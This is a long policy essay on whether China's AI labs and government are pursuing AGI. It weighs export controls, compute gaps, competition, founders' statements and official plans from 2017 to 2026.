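AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives figures that help separate the effect of higher prices from that of lower spending. It tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, which spent roughly a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. At that higher price, they get about 16 per cent as much compute as American companies. Without the extra cost, they would get 25 per cent as much. If they matched American spending but still paid the higher price, they would get more than 60 per cent as much.

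By this calculation, lack of spending explains more of the gap than the controls do. That probably understates the effect of the controls, because prices don't reflect whether chips are available. A company that has to wait over a year for Huawei's latest chips may have money it can't spend. Still, the figures cast some doubt on the view that Chinese labs would match American ones if Washington lifted its restrictions.

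### Why the models are closer than the compute

Even a large difference in compute can translate into a fairly short delay, which may explain why China is only about six months behind with so little of it. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a lab with a sixteenth of the compute is working at the scale its rivals reached a little under two years earlier. Training methods also improve and spread, which shortens the delay. Heffernan reports the Institute for Progress's estimate that a 16-fold compute advantage would give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes roughly half of that lead.

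Chinese labs have also worked hard on efficiency, and Brookings describes three of their techniques. A mixture-of-experts model consists of many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Sparse attention compares each word with only selected parts of the earlier text, which greatly reduces computation on long documents. Quantisation saves memory by storing the numbers inside a model less precisely. Alibaba's use of it can halve the memory a model needs, and Moonshot has applied it during training as well as afterwards. American labs can use the same techniques, but a lab with few chips has a stronger reason to develop them as far as possible.

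Scarcity also makes open release more attractive. A lab that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, lets other companies run it on their own chips. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American computing infrastructure now helps Chinese models spread. Moonshot can therefore reach users it doesn't have the capacity to serve itself. It earns less from them, but free models can still attract customers for paid services.

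### Did the controls push China towards open models?

Jin and colleagues looked for evidence that American restrictions had encouraged this strategy. They counted forks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes in their own account. They compared forks of projects related to language models with forks of other projects around four events: the American CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

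After these events, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers classed as Chinese, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects. The rise was only 0.012 among developers classed as American. The difference was greatest around the export controls that directly restricted advanced computing.

The study's weak point is that it used the time of day to identify Chinese activity, assigning every fork made before 18:00 to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub records time in UTC, so the "Chinese" group also includes Europe's working day and the American morning. Because that group covers 18 of the 24 hours, its rise would be three times as large as the American group's even if forking had increased equally at all hours. The rise was actually about 12 times as large, so the time split alone doesn't explain it, but some of the extra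 activity may have come from Europe or India. Other news may also have contributed, such as DeepSeek's release of V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls.

Jin and colleagues also counted research papers on six ways of saving compute, including compression, more efficient training and running models on phones. They found that China's output on these subjects grew relative to America's after the third quarter of 2022. But they compared numbers of contributions rather than shares of each country's research. Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall, so the same result could have appeared without any shift towards efficiency.

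The study is fairly good evidence that interest in open models grew as the controls tightened, and weaker evidence that the controls caused it. Chinese policy had favoured open source before October 2022, including in the five-year plan that began in 2021. Z.ai and Moonshot used to keep some models closed and later became more open. DeepSeek's success with open models is at least as plausible a reason for that change as the shortage of chips.

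Open release may also help less at the frontier than elsewhere. Jin and colleagues found that the best versions modified by outside developers often beat the original models, but the advantage was smaller for larger models.

### Competition as a separate cause

Competition can explain why someone would start an AI lab. A chip shortage can't, though it can explain why a lab moves slowly or releases its models openly. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first big export controls. Baidu, the Chinese search company, showed its own chatbot the following March, and DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023. ChatGPT had shown what a language model could do, which is a much more natural reason to found a lab than chips becoming harder to buy. But ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation, because Z.ai and MiniMax already existed.

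Because the two dates are so close, comparisons of Chinese AI before and after the controls are also harder to interpret. A change that began in late 2022 could be a response to scarce chips, to ChatGPT, or to both. Jin and colleagues' count of research papers has this problem, since its baseline is the quarter just before both events.

Rivalry within China is at least as intense as rivalry with the United States. DeepSeek set off the collapse in model prices in 2024, according to the newsletter China Innovation Watch (2026). Z.ai and MiniMax had to change their business models before listing their shares, and each was losing more than $10 for every dollar it earned. Another well-known start-up, 01.AI, retreated from building its own foundation models.

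Companies with losses on that scale need a steady supply of new models to keep investors interested. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. That regular schedule suggests a need to keep showing progress more than a response to each American release, though three models are a small sample. When Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned date of November 2026, the company released GLM-5.4, based on an existing and much smaller model. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation. If so, the pace of Chinese labs depends on access to American models as well as American chips.

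Competition can also hinder the pursuit of AGI. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder and chief scientist, told the Tsinghua conference that young Chinese researchers could pursue deeper breakthroughs if the pressure to keep delivering products eased. Competing to release a new model every six months leaves companies with fewer people and chips for riskier research.

American talk of a race adds to the pressure. US officials have warned of an "AI arms race", and OpenAI has said that China is determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies had a commanding lead and another in which China was close to the frontier. The company urged tighter controls to bring about the first scenario. CSIS describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach AGI will begin a hundred-year dynasty.

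This talk affects Chinese labs most directly by helping to justify the chip controls. Qian argues that American policymakers have never decided how large a lead would be enough, so almost any Chinese success can become a reason for more restrictions. There is less evidence that the talk has changed what Chinese labs want. In June 2026 Semafor reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double every department and that Z.ai would spend the proceeds of a share listing in mainland China on AGI. Semafor presented both plans as efforts to compete with the United States, but a lab that wanted AGI for its own reasons would make the same plans. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who oversees science policy, has said that China won't engage in "unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's Believer dismissed such remarks as diplomacy.

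### Were the chips there all along?

ChinaTalk's Skeptic makes the best objection to the chip-shortage explanation. China added a million or more chips in 2024, and the Skeptic argued that they were scattered because too few investors believed in AGI. Funding at the time fits that account. By early 2025 Alibaba had put about $1 billion into Moonshot, while Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI. A year earlier Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a prominent Chinese venture capitalist, had called believers in AGI "delusional".

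CSIS, which puts great weight on compute, supports part of this objection. It argues that national totals matter less than whether one lab can get enough chips in one place, and that China already had enough to match the largest American training run of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. CSIS expected Beijing to concentrate its chips for this purpose, but it also expected the strategy to fail eventually because a single frontier model might need millions of chips by 2030.

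Part of the reply is that a million scattered chips are not equivalent to ten large clusters. The chips come from different makers, and linking huge numbers of them requires advanced networking and software. RAND considers no Chinese alternative equal to Nvidia in these areas. The young labs were also poorly placed to build large clusters themselves. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. The AI Futures Project notes that the available chips are divided among many companies in the United States too. But American companies have so many chips that several of them can still build enormous clusters.

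The situation has also changed since early 2025. Világgazdaság reports little sign of a glut and says chip rental prices are rising, mainly because AI agents use so much computing power. Lin also describes a real shortage, with labs stretched to the limit by daily demand. Larger sites also now exist. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion. That is close to the scale that the Skeptic said nobody in China was building, but only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

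Investors have also become more willing. By February 2025, Zhu was saying that DeepSeek had almost made him believe in AGI, and Z.ai and MiniMax went public less than a year later.

The objection therefore explains 2024 better than late 2026. In 2024 China had enough chips for at least one very large cluster, but nobody paid to assemble it, so a chip shortage can't be the only reason no such cluster existed. Since then demand has caught up with supply, and extra chips would probably be used quickly. But much of that demand comes from people using AI agents, and a cloud company can make money from that use without believing in AGI.

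## The view that companies pursue AGI while Beijing wants applications

On the third view, some Chinese founders are pursuing AGI, while the country's leadership mainly wants AI to raise productivity, make up for an ageing workforce and remain under Party control. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. This view is compatible with much of the evidence for the other two. State money may explain why China has so many AI companies, and scarce chips may explain why they move more slowly than American ones, but neither explains why Liang Wenfeng wants AGI.

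### The argument that China isn't racing

In The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. These advisers saw current AI methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. The leaders wanted an economy less dependent on cheap exports and saw wide use of AI as a way to get there.

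The argument is strongest on how Beijing responded when Chinese models improved. Z.ai's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3 came close to the best Western models in 2024. According to The Wire China article, the government then promoted adoption harder, with no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. The claim about advisers is harder to check, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke don't say how many they had in mind. They also wrote that the real race was between American companies, without discussing the Chinese founders who had already named AGI as their goal. By the time The Wire China published the opposite argument a year later, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 had made that omission look worse.

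Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim is easier to defend. He calls the story that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Rendall and colleagues largely agree, though they limit their judgement to what China says and does in public. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if enough Americans insist that it already is.

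American companies have found the story useful. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. That is a good reason to distrust such claims, but the motives behind them don't show whether China wants AGI.

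Transformer has better evidence about the government itself. As of May 2026, Beijing had made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Such a government could still come to want AGI, but only if it first believed AGI was just a few years away.

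### Why ChinaTalk's author sided with the Skeptic

An anonymous writer reached a similar conclusion in a debate published by ChinaTalk in April 2025. The Skeptic's strongest evidence was the bureaucracy's response after the Politburo first mentioned *tongyong rengong zhineng* in 2023. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology included the term in a funding round, but the projects it described involved data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, about a hundredth of the size of the American clusters cited in the debate. The ministry also grouped the subject with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. An earlier AI "megaproject" had spent only $300 million, spread across dozens of small research projects.

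Regulators didn't seem to be in a hurry either. Baidu had to wait months for rules and a licence before it could open its chatbot to the public.

The Believer replied that DeepSeek had changed the leadership's mind. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi Jinping in early 2025. ChinaTalk's Skeptic pointed out that the best seats at the Xi meeting went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. Liang and Li had reportedly discussed the government's annual work report, which later promised wide use of large models and more AI-enabled phones and computers. The report contained no sign that Liang had asked for help with AGI.

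The author thought the Skeptic had the better case on government policy because there was no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. AI was one priority technology among many, officials mostly discussed uses such as industrial automation, and nobody had set up a single large AGI project. More centralised resources and a different public tone could have changed the author's mind.

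Some of this has since happened. When the debate appeared, Forbes estimated DeepSeek's value at between $1 billion and $10 billion. In 2026 the company raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, at a valuation of about $54 billion before the new money, according to an article translated by Sinocism (2026). The Skeptic's claim that no investor was willing to bet big on AGI is now much harder to defend.

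The evidence that official tone has changed is mixed. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that the applications-only reading has become harder to sustain, because the new five-year plan treats AGI as separate from general-purpose large models. Transformer draws the opposite conclusion from the same plan, because it commits the government only to "explore development paths" for AGI. Both could be right, since a government can use the term to mean AGI and still commit very little to pursuing it. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. That is the language of a race, but Chen was writing about AI in general rather than AGI specifically.

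There is little sign that the government has concentrated resources. Liang reportedly told investors in 2026 that China was spreading its resources thinly across far too many companies building foundation models, while the United States had perhaps three. He expected the market to reduce China's number to three or four, and didn't mention the state doing it.

### Several races at once

Kyle Chan writes for Brookings that American firms are spending huge sums to reach AGI, while Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. ByteDance and ZTE have launched a phone with an assistant that can operate apps by itself. Chan attributes this pattern to limited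 chips and money as well as to Beijing's policy, so his account overlaps with the view that scarcity drives Chinese AI.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin describes how these companies make money. Z.ai earns more than 60 per cent of its revenue by installing models on business customers' own systems. MiniMax earns about 70 per cent of its revenue from foreign customers who pay to connect their software to its models. Graylin also argues that companies released their models openly for their own commercial reasons. Alibaba wanted cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted researchers, and MiniMax wanted outside developers.

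Revenue is a poor guide to a lab's final aim, though. OpenAI also sells software to businesses, and few people doubt that it wants to build AGI. Chan acknowledges that some Chinese executives talk about AGI and cites Liang and Alibaba's Eddie Wu as exceptions, but there are others.

### What the founders and executives say

By April 2025 the heads of all four young labs had named AGI as a goal. Yang Zhilin called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next decade, and ChinaTalk quotes Liang as saying, "Our destination is AGI." Tang Jie said that Z.ai was researching superintelligence and how to align it, and that it aimed to lead the world. Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's year-long retreat in the 1930s, so he presumably expected it to be hard. In early 2025 Wu called AGI Alibaba's ultimate goal, and that September he declared it a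 certainty.

In 2026 Tencent joined the Chinese companies pursuing AGI. Yao Shunyu, who worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent, told an event in Beijing that his personal goal was to establish "a long-term AGI organisation" in China, NDTV reported. He also suggested there that China's advantage might lie in smaller, more efficient models that handle everyday tasks reliably. Yao seems to hold both ambitions, which makes it harder to sort Chinese companies into those that want AGI and those that want applications.

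DeepSeek made its ambitions plainer when it set out to expand in June 2026. Its recruitment drive included the line "Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI" (Hale, 2026, *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*). The company was looking for both newcomers and established AI talent, according to Xu (2026), in *DeepSeek on hiring spree*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) reported that it was still expanding rapidly in late October.

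These executives may have less advanced AI in mind than their American counterparts. A forum post by jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, gives the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they take human-level AI seriously but not AI far beyond it. Wu, who named superintelligence as the final goal, is a clear exception, and Tang is probably another. The distinction may not last. The same post reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Yao calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

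Other prominent figures are more doubtful. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there. He predicted that it would take until at least 2034, while Elon Musk was forecasting 2026, according to *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026). Ya-Qin Zhang, a former Baidu president now at Tsinghua University, says in The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* that most Chinese firms concentrate on applying AI. Zhang is probably right, but most American firms that use AI don't try to build AGI either, and a serious attempt needs only a few well-funded labs.

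### What their statements can show

Talking about AGI helps companies attract ambitious researchers and gives investors a reason to tolerate losses. DeepSeek's line about the eve of AGI was part of a recruitment drive, and Liang's fullest account of his plans comes from a fundraising meeting. Li also has a commercial interest in voicing doubts, since Baidu has a search engine and a robotaxi service to promote. Even a sincere statement shows only what someone wants, and Qian warns that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

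What a founder gives up for the goal is more informative, and the evidence on Liang is fairly strong. He told investors in May 2026 that open-source AGI research would come before commercialisation, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026). An apparent transcript of a four-hour investor meeting leaked in July. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* gives extracts in English but notes that Liang hasn't confirmed the recording.

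In the transcript, Liang says that each new model should first be useful to DeepSeek itself, so that it can help build the next one. He thinks the next big problem is continual learning, which would let a model keep learning on its own after training. He admits that nobody has yet found a method that works, and he would probably have promised more if he cared only about raising money.

DeepSeek's management fits these priorities. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the lab put so little effort into its consumer products that it considered closing them in 2025. Researchers can spend about half their working time on projects they choose, and they rarely work overtime. Liang did not sound to ChinaTalk as if he was racing against time. He can therefore be sincere about pursuing AGI without racing to reach it first.

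Liang also put 20 billion yuan of his own money into the 2026 funding round, about 40 per cent of the total. Leading the round kept him in control of the company (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). This makes his investment less clear as evidence that he believes in AGI. He also told investors that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its existing models.

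There is less evidence about the other executives. Wu runs a cloud business that will grow whether or not AGI arrives. Transformer argues that Chinese labs invest too little, compared with Western labs, to match their talk, and notes that Z.ai had raised only around $2 billion in total. But the amount a lab raises depends on its access to capital as much as on its conviction. DeepSeek later raised nearly four times Z.ai's total in a single round.

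### Whether DeepSeek's goal came before the state's attention

DeepSeek is the best available test of whether founders chose to pursue AGI on their own initiative. High-Flyer, the hedge fund of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was its only funder until 2026. Liang said during those years that his principle was to avoid outside fundraising, a stock-market listing and commercialisation. Z.ai is a less useful test because it came out of Tsinghua, a state university.

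DeepSeek's founding date is inconclusive evidence. The company began in 2023, the year the Politburo first used the Chinese term for AGI, but the state was already interested in the field and had backed BIGAI since 2020. Officials took an interest in DeepSeek itself much later. Liang was already describing his AGI ambitions in an interview published in July 2024, about half a year before he met the premier.

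Graylin goes further, saying that neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. He gives no evidence for this, and it is probably an exaggeration, since DeepSeek had published its models and started a price war in 2024. But the lab had a rich owner and no outside investors, so it had little need to adopt a goal to please officials. There is good evidence that Liang's goal is his own, though he may well have known that the state was interested in the subject.

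### The objection that support amounts to a shared aim

Critics can argue that the leaders' private beliefs hardly matter if they fund and promote the labs anyway. Yao announced his plan for an AGI organisation at an event that local authorities co-hosted and senior Beijing officials attended. Moonshot released Kimi K3 during the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Xi gave the keynote. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* calls the timing "seemingly coordinated". A state AI fund invested in DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation essay calls the whole effort a "single, state-directed project".

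This objection is reasonable for someone who wants to know how soon a Chinese lab might reach AGI, because money and computing power help a lab whatever the motives of the people who provide them. It is weaker as an account of what Beijing wants. The state fund put in 1 billion yuan, about 2 per cent of DeepSeek's round. Officials promote many other technologies too, and visitors to the Shanghai conference mostly crowded around the humanoid robots. Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, found that Xi's speech there was mainly about people working alongside intelligent machines and keeping control of them.

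If Beijing shared the companies' goal of building AGI, that should also show when the goal conflicts with its other priorities. Liang described computing power as DeepSeek's biggest constraint, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Yet when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect China's own chip industry, a decision that a government fully sharing Liang's goal would have found difficult.

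Liang's remark to investors that "the government won't give me a single cent" doesn't prove that DeepSeek is independent of the state. ChinaTalk thinks he was probably reassuring them that he would manage the company's money carefully. Liang also said that DeepSeek buys Huawei chips mainly to support a domestic hardware industry, a goal that matters more to Beijing than to an AGI lab. Graylin accepts that the state can direct these companies when it thinks vital national interests are at stake, and cites its recent push for leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. Founders can therefore pursue AGI for their own reasons and still have to follow Beijing's wishes about the hardware they use.

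## What China's official documents say about AGI

Between 2017 and late 2026, China's leaders published many plans, speeches and guidelines on AI. The term 通用人工智能, which can mean AGI or general-purpose AI, appears in only a few of them, usually once and without a definition. The surrounding text is often more informative than the term, because it shows which aims officials backed with numbers, money or deadlines and which they only mentioned.

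### One line in the 2017 plan

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, released on 20 July 2017, uses the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, only once. The term appears in a box that lists eight areas of basic theory. The first area is big-data intelligence, and its last research topic is mathematical models and theory for "data-driven" AGI. The plan sets no budget or deadline for this topic. English readers can easily miss the reference because DigiChina translated the topic as "data-driven common AI data models and theories".

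The plan's boldest language about human-level intelligence is in a separate passage on "hybrid enhanced intelligence", which combines human and machine thinking. The drafters wanted such systems to approach or exceed human levels of learning and reasoning. That goal is closer to the usual English sense of AGI than anything they used the Chinese term for, although these systems would keep a person involved.

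The plan's measurable goals were about the size of the industry. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The targets for related industries were 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan. The 10 trillion yuan figure was still in use in March 2026. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, reports that Zheng Shanjie, head of the state planning agency, cited a projection that month that AI-related output would pass that amount by 2030.

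The State Council also told officials to stay "oriented toward application" and to let companies take the lead in choosing technical routes. Application had been an official principle for eight years when the Politburo used nearly the same phrase in 2025, though some observers took it as a sign that Beijing was turning away from frontier research.

Officials used the term occasionally over the next few years. In *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, the ChinaTalk writer Irene mentions both a 2019 article in the state prosecutors' newspaper about who is to blame when an "AGI robot" commits a crime and an "AGI Innovation Park" that the city of Beijing began funding in 2021.

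### The Politburo's sentence and the People's Daily explanation

The Politburo meeting of 28 April 2023 was about the economy. In the official summary, the sentence on 通用人工智能 comes right after passages on electric vehicles, charging stations, energy storage and the power grid. In that sentence, the Politburo calls for attention to the technology's development, a good environment for innovation, and prevention of risks. Irene thought it was the first time the phrase had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi.

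ChatGPT had been out for five months, and the leaders may have meant chatbots. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, used the same term when discussing ChatGPT's effects. Wu expected general AI technology to identify what users want faster and more accurately, which sounds more like a better search engine than a machine that can do any job.

A couple of months after the meeting, the Party newspaper *People's Daily* published an opinion article that referred to the Politburo's sentence. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, it distinguished specialised AI from general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do several kinds of task, and said the general kind was still in its "early stages". Party media often publish such articles to clarify a brief statement by the leadership, so this one is good evidence of what the Politburo meant, though it is not an official definition. The Star's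 *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023), whose headline is about industry, covers a *People's Daily* article from late June, possibly the same one.

*People's Daily* has also carried bolder claims. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who runs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote there that the field was moving "from weak AI to strong AI". Strong AI is an older name for something close to AGI. He also called AI a commanding height in competition between great powers. But he wrote this as a scientist, just after DeepSeek released R1, and as the head of a large AI laboratory he has reasons to make the subject sound urgent.

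### The industry ministry's 1,024 chips

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) turned the Politburo's sentence into a competition that companies could enter. Its 2023 notice invited teams to compete in four fields, one of which was 通用人工智能. MERICS's *China's competition-based research model + Tax benefits for chips and machinery* reports 52 "innovation challenges" across the four fields, each with technical requirements and government support for the teams chosen.

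ChinaTalk's Skeptic treated the computing target of 1,024 chips by 2025 as proof that the ministry wasn't serious about AGI. The ministry's task list weakens that argument a little, because 1,024 was a minimum. Teams had to build a cluster that could grow to at least 1,024 chips and deliver more than 500 petaflops (500 million billion calculations a second). In the same list, the ministry asked for a Chinese training chip capable of at least 500 teraflops. At that speed, 1,024 chips would deliver 512 petaflops, so the ministry was probably picturing a single cluster of about the minimum size.

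The other requirements suggest that the aim was to make Chinese chips work together. The cluster had to run mainstream AI software, waste little electricity, and resume an interrupted training run within minutes. These were sensible requirements for an industry that had just lost access to Nvidia's best chips. They show that the ministry would have accepted a very small cluster under an AGI heading, but they are weak evidence of how much computing power officials thought AGI would need.

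MIIT's 2025 notice for a similar competition no longer lists general AI as a separate field. Its four main fields are the foundations of the AI industry, "AI + manufacturing", smart products, and shared technical support. Some of the individual tasks may still have involved general AI.

### The 2025 study session and AI Plus

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. The official Chinese summary opens with Xi's instruction to use the new nationwide system, persist in self-reliance and emphasise applications. Xi said China still had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies, and called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software to build a system of AI hardware and software that China could control. He wanted companies to lead the work and the state to help through tax policy, intellectual property rules and government purchasing.

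Xi also asked for new laws and for monitoring of AI risks, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*. The session is good evidence that the leadership considered AI important and worried about foreign chips. It is much weaker evidence that the leadership wanted AGI, since a government that wanted only reliable factory software would also want its own chips.

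Four months later the State Council issued the AI Plus policy. Until then AI Plus had been more a slogan than a plan, and a study for the Carnegie Endowment had called it a "policy meme", useful mainly because officials could rally around it. Under the new policy, AI should be deeply integrated into six areas by 2027, and more than 70 per cent of potential users should have adopted the new generation of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by then. The adoption target rises to more than 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

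The six areas are science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Science comes first, and the opening paragraph promises a "revolutionary leap" in productivity, so the policy is about more than putting existing AI tools into workplaces. But the numerical targets measure only adoption. A lab that built AGI in secret would not raise the figure, and China could reach 90 per cent with models no better than those of 2025.

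### What the five-year plan says

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. The AGI clause is in chapter 12, which covers computing power, algorithms and data. EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, encourages work on AI agents, embodied AI and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

The next sentence promotes general-purpose large language models alongside models for particular industries. Since those models already existed and are covered in a separate sentence, the term probably means something more advanced than current systems, though the drafters didn't say how advanced.

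They committed much less to it than to some other goals in the same plan:

| Subject | What the plan promises |
|---|---|
| AGI | To explore pathways towards it |
| Very large AI computing clusters | Feasibility studies |
| Brain-inspired general intelligence | To build a system |
| Chips, machine tools, basic software and similar technologies | "Unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" |
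| Advanced 5G mobile networks | 500,000 new base stations |
| Nuclear power | About 110 gigawatts in operation |

The plan's strongest language is about technologies that foreigners can cut off. AI has its own entry among the plan's scientific frontiers, covering chips, software, new model designs and research into how models reach their decisions. The plan gives figures for mobile networks and power stations but not for AGI.

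Two other lines deserve more attention than they have received. The feasibility studies for very large computing clusters matter more to a frontier lab than the AGI clause does, because the Skeptic said China lacked such clusters. A feasibility study may not lead to construction, but it is a step towards it. The plan to construct a brain-inspired general intelligence system uses a firmer verb than "explore", but it appears under brain science, next to research on treating brain diseases, so it may refer to a scientific project with little connection to the companies that make language models.

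AI as a whole takes up far more space in the new plan than in the previous one. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. AI Safety in China counted 30 in the new plan. They must have counted differently, but either figure is a large increase. Most of the added text concerns computing power, data, safety, jobs and the use of AI in existing industries.

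### Later statements in 2026

Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Xinhua, the state news agency, published an English version, *Full text* (2026). Xi asked how people should live with "thinking machines" and said AI should remain a "trusted tool" under human control. The speech's four central proposals deal with open innovation, safety, respect for different cultures, and international governance, and none of them mentions AGI.

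Xi did mention AI Plus, and said the core industries of China's smart economy were worth at least 1 trillion yuan. The 2017 plan used a slightly different category, but the figure suggests that China may have reached the plan's 2030 target for the core industry several years early. Xi was speaking to foreign guests and promoting a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai, so he was unlikely to announce an AGI programme there even if one existed.

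In September, after a state visit, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the American summary of the two presidents' talks, which used "super intelligence" where one would expect "artificial intelligence". The spokesperson said that Beijing respected the American choice of term, called the advance of AI "an ongoing process", and suggested that the two sides keep talking as it developed, according to Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Beijing carefully avoided either adopting the American term or calling superintelligence a fantasy, and it did not commit to a view on when such systems might arrive.

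In October 2026 the Party and the State Council issued joint guidelines on "new productive forces", Xi's phrase for growth based on advanced technology. They promised to use the new nationwide system to speed up important products, to seek breakthroughs in AI theory and core technologies, and to provide more computing power and data. Reuters reported that they also warned against "blind investment" and "swarm-like" rushes into fashionable fields. Officials responsible for large losses would be held to account.

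That warning probably matters more to local officials than any general encouragement to innovate. An official who funds a factory robot scheme can point to a factory, while one who funds a giant training cluster may have only an expensive model that a rival overtakes six months later. The guidelines don't forbid funding such clusters, but they make the personal consequences of failure worse for officials. They could also help the strongest labs if local governments stop spreading money and chips across weak projects, which would suit an AGI strategy well.

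### Which document was first

Sources disagree about whether the five-year plan was the first major national document to name AGI. If the Chinese term is what counts, it wasn't, because the State Council used the term in a national plan in 2017, nearly nine years earlier. AI Safety in China makes the narrower claim that the five-year plan contains the first mention in a major national policy document since the Politburo mentioned AGI in 2023. If that is right, neither the April 2025 summary nor AI Plus includes the term. The newsletter calls the 2023 meeting a study session, but it was an economic meeting, so the mention looks more like one item in a list of promising industries.

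The 2026 plan seems to be the first five-year plan to include the term. AI Safety in China describes the clause as the most novel addition to the section on AI. The term has risen in status, from a list of research topics in 2017 to a leadership statement in 2023 and China's most authoritative economic plan in 2026. But if AGI means human-level AI, none of these documents clearly names it, though the five-year plan comes closest.

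### How much a brief mention matters

AI Safety in China calls the clause in the five-year plan "deliberately cautious". Its language about exploring pathways implies no deadline and no confidence in any single method. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited DigiChina's forum, notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for one year, doesn't mention AGI. Costigan thinks the government considered AGI important enough to include in the five-year plan but not urgent enough for the annual report.

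Supporters of the state-strategy view can reply that in China even a short phrase from top leaders gets officials to act and spend money. They can point to 2023, when the city of Beijing published its measures within weeks of the Politburo's sentence. In October, five Shanghai agencies promised in a joint notice on large AI models to create an "innovation ecosystem" for 通用人工智能, almost exactly the Politburo's wording. MIIT launched its competition the same autumn, and Chongqing's economic commission passed the call down to every district.

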